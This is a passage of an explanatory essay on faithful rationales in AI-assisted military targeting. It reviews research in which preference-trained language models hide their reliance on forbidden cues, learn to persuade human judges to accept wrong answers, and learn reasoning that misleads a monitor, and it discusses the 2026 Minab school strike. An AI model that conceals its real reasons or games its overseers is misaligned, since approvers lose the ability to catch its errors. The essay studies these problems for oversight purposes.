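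BiasQA gives clearer evidence that selection increased reliance on forbidden information. The profession's effect on stereotyped answers rose from 7.6 to 20.9 points. Admissions also rose, but by less. The judge was less reliable here than on Math Book, agreeing with the researchers' own labels on 79% of a sample, compared with 95%.

#### Training on the reward model's choices

Ferreira and colleagues then changed the model itself, using direct preference optimisation. For each training question, they generated ten responses, ranked them with a reward model, and trained the language model to make the top response more likely relative to the bottom one. This method also uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but replaces the reward model's score with a measure of how much more probable the response has become since training began.

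They counted a response as unfaithful if the model gave the right answer (or the stereotyped one) only when the forbidden information was present, and didn't admit using it. The table gives the share of such responses. "Majority" means they generated 16 responses to each question and judged the model by what most of those responses did.

| | Math Book, one answer | Math Book, majority | BiasQA, one answer | BiasQA, majority |
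|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| After training with the smaller reward model | 25.7% | 34.0% | 13.2% | 9.8% |
| After training with the larger reward model | 27.2% | 33.9% | 20.8% | 25.0% |

Six of the eight figures rose. But the share of unfaithful responses on BiasQA fell with the smaller reward model, so the effect depends heavily on which reward model a developer uses. Admissions on Math Book also rose when the model gave one answer, from 1.6% to just over 4%, although the advantage from the solution grew by more.

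These shares probably overstate the problem somewhat. Before training, 24.8% of the single answers on Math Book were unfaithful by this definition, yet the solution raised accuracy by only 18.1 points. So the model must have been right without the solution and wrong with it on at least 6.7% of the problems. Some answers evidently change whenever the prompt does, and a few of those counted as unfaithful may have changed for that reason alone.

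Both Llama models were small, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Meta had already trained them to follow instructions. The experiments therefore show how further preference training affects a model that already hides its use of the solutions. In both settings, the model is also forbidden to use something that helps it score well. This conflict may be weaker for a targeting model, which is allowed to read a facilities database.

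### Telling the reward model what drove the answer

A reward model can't observe the computation behind a response, but developers can give it evidence about that computation. Ferreira and colleagues compared each response with one the model gave without the forbidden information. If the answers differed, they added a sentence such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK" to the text before scoring it. The reward model could then give the response a lower score even if the response itself didn't reveal that the model had used the information.

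They tried two rules for adding the sentence. The simple rule added it whenever the two answers differed. The strict rule added it only if the forbidden information had also turned a wrong answer into a right one, or a neutral answer into a stereotyped one. The strict rule is more accurate, but it requires the developer to know which answer the cue favours.

In best-of-16 selection with the larger reward model, the strict rule removed 41% of the advantage from the forbidden solution and 71% of the effect of the profession. The simple rule removed 9% and 32%, respectively. Adding the sentence to every response made little difference, so the improvement came from the information and not just from the wording.

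The rules had less consistent effects on preference training. In the BiasQA majority test, the unfaithful share fell from 25.0% to 11.7% with the strict rule and 7.5% with the simple one. On Math Book it hardly changed, from 33.9% to 32.5% with the strict rule and 35.2% with the simple one. In a preliminary test on software questions, which the models had not trained on, admissions were about as rare as without the repair.

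For targeting, it matters how the repair worked. On Math Book, best-of-16 selection with the strict rule produced responses that relied on the solution less, but only 1.8% of them admitted using it, against 1.7% without the rule. The repair discouraged the model from using the forbidden information and did little to make it more candid. (BiasQA was different in one respect, since preference training with the simple rule raised admissions in the majority test from 7.2% to 19.0%.)

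Discouraging a model from using a solution is right when the solution is forbidden, but an approver needs the model to mention a database entry, not ignore it. A developer would have to reward rationales that agree with the result of a rerun without the label. A rationale that names the label would score well if the nomination disappears in that rerun, and badly if it doesn't. Ferreira and colleagues did not try this, but their method already produces the information needed.

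Somebody also has to decide what to remove from the file. Ferreira and colleagues suggest listing sensitive attributes and having language models find and rewrite the passages that contain them. For targeting, the list might include old database entries, earlier nominations of the same building and the ethnicity of its neighbourhood. As with any counterfactual test, the reward would miss influences that nobody had listed.

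Ferreira and colleagues describe another remedy, from Turpin and others (2025), in which a model is trained to say when it has used a cue before it goes through preference training. They warn that preference training could undo this if the reward model cannot check faithfulness. A developer who adds this step would therefore need to retest the model after every later round of training.

### Whether raters mark down an honest reason

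The harm depends on raters disliking the model's real reason. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested something close to this. They planted cues such as the Stanford professor's opinion. Whenever a cue changed a model's answer, they generated more responses to the same question and looked for two with the same answer, one that described the cue's influence and one that left it out.

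Chua and Evans had no access to the developers' reward models, so they asked GPT-4o to rate each response out of ten for how well it followed the user's instructions. Ignoring ties, the response that left out the cue scored higher 63% of the time for Google's Gemini reasoning model and 71% for the Qwen one. A breakdown by type of cue gives higher figures, from 65% to 100%, which are hard to reconcile with the overall ones and have wide margins of error. Chua and Evans call this evidence indirect, and GPT-4o with a short instruction may well score responses differently from a reward model trained on human choices.

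The examples show why a rater might prefer the omission. In one honest response, the model finds that the first option fits best, notes that the professor chose the second, and defers to the professor. This can look muddled next to a response that only argues for the second option. Chua and Evans suggest that users may prefer simple responses to ones that backtrack, and that a reward model may mistake a true report of influence for an invention.

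Length has a similar effect. In Chua and Evans's pairs, the shorter response was the one that did not mention the cue 69% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. An approver with 20 seconds wants a short rationale, but training a model to write short rationales may also teach it to leave out its real reason.

Responses that left out the professor won 74% to 84% of the time, although no instruction told the model to ignore him. In Ferreira and colleagues' test, by contrast, removing the instruction also removed the penalty for honesty. One likely explanation is that looking up a worked solution is sensible when nobody forbids it, and it leads to the right answer. Deferring to a professor against one's own analysis looks weak, and in these experiments it usually led to a wrong answer.

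If that is the explanation, the effect on the munitions rationale depends on how much raters trust the database. Raters who trust it may score "the database lists it as a munitions store" above a paragraph about trucks. Raters who know that old entries are unreliable would probably score it lower. The second group understands targeting better, but its ratings reward the model more for omitting the label. Better guidance for raters could therefore make rationales less faithful, unless raters can also see what drove the nomination.

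### How often people accept wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how preference-trained models affect people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for preference training with a reward model. They trained two models, each with 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choices. The other wrote computer programs.

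Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs and had ten minutes. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether a response came from the model before or after preference training.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments and the other on chatbot users' general preferences. For the programs, they rewarded the model when each program passed its two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

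| Task and reward | Judges' verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Wrong responses that judges accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the responses, but the models barely got better at the tasks. When the reward came from judgements of arguments, the judges did worse than chance. They weren't being lazy, since they used the full three minutes on the questions before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards.

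The untrained model's arguments often had obvious flaws. Some began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, its invented evidence was more believable, and its quotations seemed to support its choice. The judges could have checked those quotations against the passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too much to read carefully in three minutes.

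A genuine but misleading quotation closely parallels the trucks and the call. Similarly, in the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test a judge wrote, and their code was harder to follow, so judges relied on tests even more.

Wen and colleagues also ran the training with a perfect reward, which depended only on whether the answer or program was correct. The models got better at the tasks. Acceptance of wrong responses rose much less than with the ordinary rewards, and overall approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the arguments were generally unconvincing and many judges chose "not sure". This suggests that arguments became persuasive under the ordinary rewards because those rewards favoured persuasion, not as a side effect of further training.

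Wen and colleagues didn't compare the arguments with the models' computations, so their study doesn't show whether the arguments were faithful. The size of the effect may also differ in current models, because a stronger model gives fewer wrong answers but may argue for them more convincingly.

### Rewarding only the answer

The perfect reward resembles the verifiable rewards that developers now use to train many reasoning models. Those rewards depend only on the answer, so a convincing rationale has no advantage over a clumsy one.

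Chua and Evans give some reason to think this helps. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly with rewards for correct answers, although it also used some reward modelling of the reasoning to prevent harmful output. When the professor's opinion changed R1's answer, its reasoning described the influence 59% of the time. The rate was 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model but isn't a reasoning model. It was 68% and 47% for the Gemini and Qwen reasoning models, and at most 13% for the seven ordinary models.

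Chua and Evans suggest that writing down the relevant considerations helps a model weigh them. Rewarding the model for right answers may then encourage it to mention a cue, even though nobody rewards the mention itself.

Several of their other results make the effect look smaller. The reasoning models rarely or never mentioned a user's "Are you sure?" as the reason for changing an answer. They mentioned a black square marking the suggested option in only 17% to 35% of the cases where it had changed their answer. They also sometimes claimed an influence that wasn't there. When the Gemini reasoning model said the professor's opinion had influenced its answer, the opinion had changed the answer only 24% of the time.

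The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward either. Reasoning models often wrote two to five times as much as ordinary ones, which gave them more room to mention the professor. DeepSeek also fine-tuned a Llama model to imitate R1's reasoning, without applying reinforcement learning to the Llama model itself. That model mentioned the professor 48% of the time, up from near zero. The training text may therefore matter as much as the reward, which suggests that fine-tuning models on rationales researchers have tested for faithfulness could be an easy remedy.

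In a less encouraging 2026 result, Gema and colleagues found that all 15 reasoning models they tested disclosed a cue less often when it came from a software tool, as a database label would. A reward that ignores the rationale doesn't penalise faithful explanations, but it doesn't directly encourage them either. However, Yeo and colleagues found that instruction-trained Gemma models generally scored higher for faithfulness on activation patching than Gemma models without that training, so training towards what users want doesn't always make faithfulness worse.

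The right answers are also harder to get for targeting than for algebra, where the developer can look them up. The developer needs records of what was really inside each building, and the obvious source is a facilities database. If the answer key comes from the same database as the label, a model that copies the label is always marked correct in training, and the reward teaches it to rely on the label even more.

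#### Keeping the reasoning away from graders

A developer could also show the reward model or human raters only the final response, not the reasoning before it. Ferreira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and others as a reason to do this. In that study, a monitor read the reasoning throughout training, and models learned to write reasoning that misled it. If nobody grades the reasoning, the reward doesn't directly train a model to make it look good.

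This protects only the text that graders don't see. A developer has good reason to grade the paragraph on the approver's screen, since users will complain if it is confusing. That paragraph could then describe trucks while the ungraded reasoning mentions the label. The more faithful reasoning doesn't help an approver who sees only the paragraph.

The screen could show the reasoning instead, but that text can be long. R1's typical response to a multiple-choice question with the professor cue was about 3,400 characters long, and a building file contains much more to discuss. The reasoning may be more faithful, but the approver would certainly take longer to read it. If developers then trained the model to write shorter and clearer reasoning, they would bring back the pressure they had tried to avoid.

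### If approvers supply the ratings

The experiments by Ferreira, Chua, Wen and their respective colleagues used algebra, pronouns, exam questions and programs, so they don't show how large the effect would be in a model tuned on intelligence files. The size would depend partly on who rates the responses.

Chatbot companies sometimes show users two responses and ask which is better, and Lodoen and Orchard presume that the companies use these choices to train later reward models. A developer of targeting software could use approvals and rejections in the same way. This would be tempting because experts would already be producing the data whenever they reviewed a nomination. But the reward model would learn to predict approval, and training with it would make the rationales better at winning approval. Evidence from Wen and colleagues suggests that approvals could rise without the nominations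 becoming more accurate.

Corrections from the field would be slow and lopsided. Somebody may eventually report what was in the grocery warehouse if the approver accepts it as a target, but probably nobody will find out if the approver wrongly rejects a real munitions store. A developer could count only nominations where evidence independent of the model later settled what the building contained, but there might be very few.

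Even then, the reward would depend on whether the building was correctly identified, not on whether the rationale was faithful. If the model nominated a real munitions store because of the label, it would earn the full reward even if its explanation cited trucks instead. To reward faithfulness as well, the developer would have to rerun the model on the altered file, as Ferreira and colleagues did, before counting the approval as a success.

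## Does a faithful explanation help when the model is wrong?

Even if a developer ensured that every rationale named what decided the nomination, the model would still wrongly nominate some warehouses as munitions stores. The approver would then receive an accurate account of how the model made each mistake. Whether that account helps the approver stop the strike depends on the kind of mistake.

### Two relations that vary separately

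A rationale's faithfulness depends on how the model reached its recommendation, not on whether the recommendation is correct about the world, so neither property implies the other. For example, a model might recommend striking a building where an armed group stores munitions, with a rationale that truthfully cites the building's database label. If the group moves the munitions out overnight while the model, the file and the rationale stay the same, the recommendation becomes wrong, but the rationale is as faithful as before because the model has not changed. If the munitions stay but the rationale instead cites trucks that played no part in the recommendation, the rationale is no longer faithful, though the recommendation is still correct.

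In the case of the grocery wholesaler, the model's faithful rationale might read "the database lists this building as military". An approver could confirm that the database lists it that way and that the model relied on the listing, and still not know what is in the building. The rationale accurately reports the model's basis, but it is a bad reason to strike because the entry is years old. If someone had inspected the building last week and updated the entry, the same rationale would be a fairly good reason.

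Faithfulness can help an approver estimate how likely a recommendation is to be correct. Suppose engineers know that nominations based on old entries are right 70% of the time and all other nominations 98% of the time. An approver who reads a faithful rationale naming an old entry should put the chance that the nomination is right at 70%. If an unfaithful rationale cites the trucks instead, the approver will put it at 98% for the same building. The faithful rationale leads to a better estimate, but only because the engineers have already measured how reliable old entries are.

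Agarwal and colleagues note that a model's reasoning can seem plausible but fail to support its prediction, have no basis in the input, or be factually wrong. A rationale with any of these defects could still be faithful. If the model invented an intercepted call while reasoning and then relied on it, a faithful rationale would have to include that call.

### Errors that a faithful rationale exposes

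A faithful rationale lets a competent reader spot some of the model's errors, such as weak inferences and reliance on irrelevant features. If the model nominated the warehouse because trucks arrive there at night, an approver who reads that reason can object that food wholesalers also take deliveries at night. Or the model might have learned that files from a certain intelligence unit usually end in approval, and nominated the building because that unit compiled the file. Any approver who read that reason would reject it as grounds for a strike.

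In a hypothetical epilepsy case from Agarwal and colleagues, the prediction depended on the weekday of the appointment. This is close to the best case for faithful explanations, because the real reason is absurd and the reader is an expert.

An unfaithful rationale can also expose an error if it is bad enough. Agarwal and colleagues reproduce an example in which a model judged whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. It answered (B), which meant plausible. When the researchers swapped the two options, it answered (B) again, which now meant implausible, and explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws, not midfielders. The position of the option may well have decided both answers. Anyone who follows football can see that the explanation is wrong, and will doubt the verdict without knowing anything about option positions.

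An approver can't count on unfaithful rationales being clumsy, because preference training tends to remove obviously bad reasons. A more plausible invented reason hides the error better. For errors that a faithful explanation would make visible, faithfulness therefore matters most when the model writes well.

### Errors that it repeats

In other cases the model's method is sound but its input is wrong. In a variant of the epilepsy example, the model does rely on the patient's white blood cell count, but the laboratory has mixed up two samples. The explanation lists the blood count, so it is faithful, and it fits what physicians know, but the count is from another patient. The physician has no more reason to object than in the original example, where the explanation was unfaithful.

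Three errors of this kind are likely in a building file. The data may be out of date, like the old label. A source's report may be false, for example if an informant who owes the wholesaler money claims that shells are hidden under the flour. Collection may also have gaps. If satellites photographed the site only at night, the file shows the trucks but not the shopkeepers who come every morning. Even a complete account of the model's processing would leave out the shopkeepers, because the model received no data about them.

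| Error | What a faithful rationale would give as the reason | What an approver could notice in it | What would reveal the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak inference | Trucks arrive at night | Ordinary businesses have night deliveries too | Thinking about the reason |
| Irrelevant feature | A particular unit compiled the file | The reason has nothing to do with munitions | Thinking about the reason |
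| Stale data | The database lists a munitions store | Nothing, unless the entry's date is shown | The date, then a recent look at the site |
| False source | An informant saw shells | Nothing, unless the approver knows the informant | A second source with no link to the first |
| Gap in collection | Trucks at night and no sign of civilians | Possibly the lack of daytime imagery | New collection |

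Designers can move some errors from the lower rows to the upper ones by telling the approver more about the data. An approver has more reason to hesitate on reading "an entry last updated nine years ago lists a munitions store" than on reading "the database lists a munitions store". Yet the second sentence may be just as faithful, since the date may not have influenced the model. If so, the approver needs the date because the model ignored it. Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to ask how the data behind a system were collected, how often anyone updates them and what irregularities they might contain. A perfectly faithful rationale could leave all of these questions unanswered, because they go beyond the model's reasoning.

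Some recommendations are wrong even though the evidence and reasoning behind them have no flaw. Probasco and colleagues use a fair coin to explain this irreducible uncertainty: many tosses will establish that heads comes up half the time, but nobody can use them to predict the next toss. Likewise, a model could draw the best available conclusion from recent, genuine evidence and still be wrong about a particular building. The approver could at most learn from the rationale that such evidence is sometimes misleading.

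### A hundred wrong recommendations

Invented numbers show how much the mix of errors matters. Take 100 wrong recommendations, each with a faithful rationale. In 40 of them the flaw is visible in the rationale, and in the other 60 it is hidden in the data. Suppose the approver catches 75% of the visible flaws and 5% of the hidden ones. The number of mistaken strikes stopped is

40 × 0.75 + 60 × 0.05 = 30 + 3 = 33

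The other 67 go ahead. Faithfulness helps only to the extent that the approver would have stopped fewer without it. Suppose that with convincing but unfaithful rationales the approver catches only 25% of the 40 with a visible flaw, because the text omits the real reason, and the same 5% of those without one. That stops 13, so faithfulness prevents 20 more mistaken strikes, all of them from those 40.

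| Situation | Stopped out of 40 | Stopped out of 60 | Total stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful rationales | 30 | 3 | 33 |
| Convincing but unfaithful rationales | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Faithful rationales and an approver who misses no visible flaw | 40 | 3 | 43 |
| Faithful rationales and a separate data check that raises the hidden catch to 50% | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Faithful rationales, but the approver acts on only a third of the flaws he or she notices | 10 | 1 | 11 |

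Preventing 20 strikes on the wrong buildings would be a large benefit. But a better reader can prevent at most 10 more, while a moderately good check on the data prevents 27 more. If 20 of the errors were visible and 80 hidden, faithful rationales would stop 19 of them, 15 visible and 4 hidden.

The errors that get past the approver are also harder to catch. Of the 67 that go ahead, 57 (85%) are hidden, compared with 60% before review. A second approver with the same skill, reading the same rationales, would stop about 7.5 of the remaining visible errors and 3 of the hidden ones. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the first approval doesn't influence the second approver.

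Suppose the 100 errors are part of a batch of 1,000 recommendations, and the approver also rejects 5% of the 900 correct ones. With faithful rationales, 855 correct and 67 wrong recommendations go ahead, so 7.3% of the approved strikes hit the wrong target. The figure is 9.2% with unfaithful rationales and would be 10% with no review. Someone reading a long list of approvals might hardly notice the difference between faithful and unfaithful rationales, but with unfaithful ones, 20 more buildings with people in them are struck by mistake.

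### What experiments with people have tested

The catch rates of 75% and 5% are made up, and existing experiments don't provide real rates for people who approve targets. They do suggest people catch more errors when the explanation makes the flaw easy to see. In the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, wrong routes visibly crossed a wall, which helped people on the largest mazes. In an older experiment by Bansal and colleagues, competent arguments for wrong answers to law-school admission questions tended to make people less accurate.

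Si and colleagues found that crowdworkers relied too much on a language model's explanation when it was wrong. In a study by Wen and colleagues, judges accepted most of a preference-trained language model's wrong answers about long passages, even though they had the passages in front of them. People can therefore miss a flaw they could have found, which is a reason to think 75% is too high for a hurried approver.

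None of these experiments varied how faithful the explanations were, so they can't show whether a faithful explanation of a mistake protects people better than an unfaithful one.

Two papers from 2026 come closer to the question, though indirectly. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, people predicted a model's behaviour rather than deciding whether to accept its advice. *Would this change your answer?* did look at mistakes, but all its predictors were models. Its results show that unfaithful explanations of mistakes can mislead, but not that faithful ones would help.

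Researchers could test this directly by giving people the same wrong recommendation with one of two rationales. One would name the input that decided the recommendation, which the researchers would identify by removing it and rerunning the model, and the other would cite inputs that made no difference. Half of the errors would come from bad inferences and half from bad data. If the reasoning above is right, the faithful rationale would reduce acceptance of the errors that came from bad inferences and make little difference to those that came from bad data. The researchers would also have to make the two rationales equally plausible. Otherwise the faithful one might do better only because it was less persuasive and led participants to reject more recommendations of every kind, including the wrong ones.

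Without such a test, only argument supports the claim that faithful rationales help people catch a model's mistakes. That argument is good when the mistake is a bad inference, but weak when it comes from bad data.

### The school in Minab

The best-documented recent case of stale targeting data is the American strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. The Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

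The Pentagon has not released its report, so most of what the public knows about the cause comes from anonymous officials. The Straits Times reported in October that officials intended to withhold the report until after the congressional elections at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*).

#### The targeting data

The school building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Central Command officers created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Reuters' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* cites two sources who said officials appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence, but adds that it was unclear how this had happened.

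The change of use was visible in satellite images. Images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Los Angeles Times describes a 2018 image that shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

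At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in an intelligence tool that was not connected to the main database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times after that without correcting the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform also displayed alerts when information needed rechecking, and that commanders in a hurry set them aside. Analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening sites first, and hadn't finished updating those of fixed sites when the strikes began. One source told CNN, "It was obviously old info." According to Straight Arrow News, two of CNN's sources said the decision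 to proceed contributed directly to the strike on the school.

#### Whether AI played a part

No published finding shows that AI chose the school or misidentified it. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not directly create targets. Officials told the newspaper that they thought the mistake was a common human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it.

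Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry later gave the Los Angeles Times a somewhat different account. They said over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, because some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. They also said the site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, was entered into Maven with other potential targets and emerged as one of those recommended for the first day. That wording leaves open whether a person or the software made the recommendation. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

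Anonymous officials have alleged that people trusted the software to catch a problem in the data. This allegation concerns automation bias and does not show that a model reasoned badly. There is also no public evidence that a language model wrote a rationale for this target, faithful or not.

#### What the case implies for faithful explanations

The case is still relevant because an honest explanation can repeat an error even when no AI is involved. An officer who said "I proposed this site because the database classifies it as a Revolutionary Guard facility" could have been describing his or her reasons honestly, but the explanation would have repeated the error in the database. A model that relied on the same entry and said so would have repeated it too.

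A commander who can state exactly which record a strike nomination came from also hasn't verified that record or shown that it was reasonable to rely on it. According to the Los Angeles Times, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target. Yeung (2026), in *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*, reports the mission's conclusion that this strike and another on the same day may have been war crimes. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved.

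The alerts are more troubling for supporters of faithful explanations. A warning that a record is old is about the most useful addition to a rationale based on that record. If CNN's sources are right, the military already had such warnings and commanders overrode them. In the last row of the earlier table, where approvers act on only a third of the flaws they notice, they stop 11 mistaken strikes instead of 33.

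The two accounts of the alerts are hard to reconcile, because it is odd for some staff to have expected software to flag stale records if other software was already doing so. Perhaps different people used different systems, or perhaps warnings appeared on so many records that they stopped meaning much. The published accounts don't show which. If people used different systems, that would favour putting the record's age in the rationale itself, where an approver can hardly miss it. If there were too many warnings, one more sentence about old data probably wouldn't change anyone's mind.

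Palantir responded to the strike by giving Maven new functions that review the underlying intelligence again, look for facts that would disqualify a target, and flag inaccuracies that people may have missed, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted by the Los Angeles Times. The person said these functions have already caught some anomalies. Such checks, which do not involve explanations, are aimed at the 60 hidden errors, whereas a faithful rationale mainly helps with the 40 visible ones.

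### What this is worth before a strike

A faithful explanation makes some errors visible. It also makes errors from stale data and false sources easier to trace, because the rationale identifies the entry or the informant. The usual defence of faithfulness is broader, holding that all errors become easier to trace. This is less convincing for a gap in collection, because missing evidence, such as a photograph nobody took, can't appear in the rationale.

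Tracing mostly helps investigators after a strike, but it could also prevent strikes later the same day. Suppose 1,000 nominations are waiting for approval, and 400 of the files contain a record more than five years old. In 100 of those 400, the nomination depended on the old record, and 30 of these 100 nominations are wrong. Analysts have time to recheck only 100 buildings. If they choose at random among the 400 files with old records, they will find 7 or 8 of the 30 mistakes on average. If they can see from faithful rationales which nominations depended on an old record, they can check those 100 and find all 30.

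This may be the strongest argument for faithful rationales before a strike, because the approver doesn't have to notice anything while reading. It would suit the situation CNN described, in which analysts had more old records than they had time to check. But the rationales must be faithful across the whole batch. If the model tends to cite trucks when it relied on a label, the list will leave out buildings that need checking.

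Engineers could produce the same list without rationales by removing the old record from each of the 400 files and running the model again several times. This would be a small job compared with sending analysts to re-examine 400 buildings. Faithful rationales save some work for an armed force that can rerun the model this way. A force that can't may have no other guide to which old records matter, and it will have to trust the rationales without having tested them.

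## Which of the two can a target approver judge?

Even a force that can rerun its model may not do so before every strike, so the approver often has little more than the text on the screen. From that text, the approver can judge whether the rationale is plausible, but not whether it is faithful or the recommendation is correct.

### What the approver has

In the munitions case, the approver has a paragraph about the trucks and the intercepted call, links to the imagery and the transcript, and perhaps a confidence score. The approver may have several minutes to decide or, by some accounts from Gaza, 20 seconds. At about four words a second, reading 80 words would take the full 20 seconds.

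| Property | What it takes to judge it | Can the approver do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Reading the rationale and noticing whether it convinces | Yes, in seconds |
| Faithful | Rerunning the model on altered copies of the file, or access to its internal values | Not from one rationale |
| Correct | Evidence about the building that doesn't come from the model or share its sources | Only with that evidence and the time to look at it |

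A single rationale can't establish that it is faithful, because a model that relied on the trucks and a model that relied on the label could write the same paragraph. An approver can occasionally show that a rationale is unfaithful. For example, if it cites a photograph that entered the file an hour after the model made the nomination, the photograph can't have led to the nomination. But the text can't prove that the model mentioned everything important.

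If the approver asks the model whether it relied on the database entry, the reply is another output of the same kind as the explanation. A model that tends to agree with its user may also answer yes because the question suggests it.

If engineers have tested the rationales for similar files and found 60% of them faithful, the approver can start from a 60% chance that this one is faithful. Reading it would change that estimate only if faithful and unfaithful rationales read differently, but preference training pushes both towards the same polished style.

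Correctness is easier to judge, but not from the trucks and the call, which fit a grocery wholesaler equally well. The approver needs evidence that would look different if the building held groceries. The evidence must also be independent, so that whatever misled the model wouldn't also distort the check. A second database that copies its entries from the first will only repeat the old label. Even a human analyst isn't fully independent after reading the nomination, because someone who expects shells may see them in a photograph of flour pallets.

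### How much each kind of evidence is worth

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between a convincing paragraph and an independent check. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. The approver finds the rationale convincing for 95% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. The two rates are close because a fluent model can argue nearly as well for a mistake as for a correct recommendation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) notes that current AI errors are often plausible but false outputs with no obvious sign of failure.

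That gives convincing rationales for 855 right recommendations and 90 wrong ones. An approver who reads a convincing rationale should therefore put the chance that the recommendation is right at 855/945, or about 90.5%, up from 90% before reading it.

Now suppose the approver compares each recommendation with recent evidence from another source. As before, 95% of the right recommendations pass, but only 30% of the wrong ones do. That leaves 855 right recommendations and 30 wrong ones, so the chance that a passing recommendation is right rises to about 96.6%.

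The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after = odds before × (share of right ones with this evidence ÷ share of wrong ones with it)

The odds start at 9 to 1. The convincing rationale multiplies them by 0.95/0.90, giving 9.5 to 1, and the check multiplies them by 0.95/0.30, giving 28.5 to 1.

| What the approver learns | Right | Wrong | Chance that the recommendation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
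| Nothing yet | 900 | 100 | 90.0% |
| The rationale is convincing | 855 | 90 | 90.5% |
| The rationale is unconvincing | 45 | 10 | 81.8% |
| The nomination passes the check | 855 | 30 | 96.6% |
| The nomination fails the check | 45 | 70 | 39.1% |

Right recommendations do equally well on both kinds of evidence, so one kind is better than the other only if fewer wrong recommendations do well on it. If the check used a database that shares the model's mistakes, and 90% of the wrong recommendations passed, it would be no better evidence than the paragraph, but the approver would still think they had verified the target.

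An unconvincing rationale is more informative than a convincing one, but it does not justify rejection by itself, because more than four in five recommendations with unconvincing rationales are still right. Rejecting all of them would stop 10 mistaken strikes and 45 correct ones. Checking 200 randomly chosen nominations instead, and rejecting those that failed the check, would stop 14 mistaken strikes and only 9 correct ones.

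The check takes much longer, however. Reading 1,000 rationales at 20 seconds each takes about five and a half hours, while 200 checks at ten minutes each take about 33 hours. An approver with only one afternoon may stop more mistakes by reading. But even with unlimited time, reading would stop at most 10 of the 100 mistakes, while checking every nomination would stop 70.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

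No experiment has measured these rates for real target approvers, but three studies have shown military personnel AI advice. The largest, *Black Box Warfare* by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, published online 2 July 2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its two experiments used a replica of the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting.

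*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, by Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, describes a plan to have participants assess target intelligence from either an AI tool or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective, or prefer the analysts because an AI tool can't be held accountable for its mistakes.

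Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky reports the direction of the difference but not its size, and cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

According to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces, "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. A reader commented under Schneier's post that the second experiment added three points of source data to each strike scenario. If that is right, the participants saw pieces of evidence rather than a rationale written by the model. This is closer to the checkable-evidence view than to a faithful explanation, although survey participants can't trace the evidence back to a satellite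 image or an informant.

The abstract doesn't mention varying whether the advice was correct or the explanation faithful. An experiment without wrong recommendations can show whom people trust, but not whether they can tell when that trust is warranted. Shereshevsky says the study found no evidence of automation bias. In a design like this, that means people did not favour the machine over the human officer. They might still have missed the machine's mistakes. Likewise, if the added data led people to approve the AI's recommendations more often, that is an improvement only if the recommendations were sound.

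According to the same comment, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and political conservatives. If so, two approvers may judge the same screen differently for reasons unrelated to the building. The comment is an anonymous reader's summary, so it deserves some caution.

### American cadets and aircraft silhouettes

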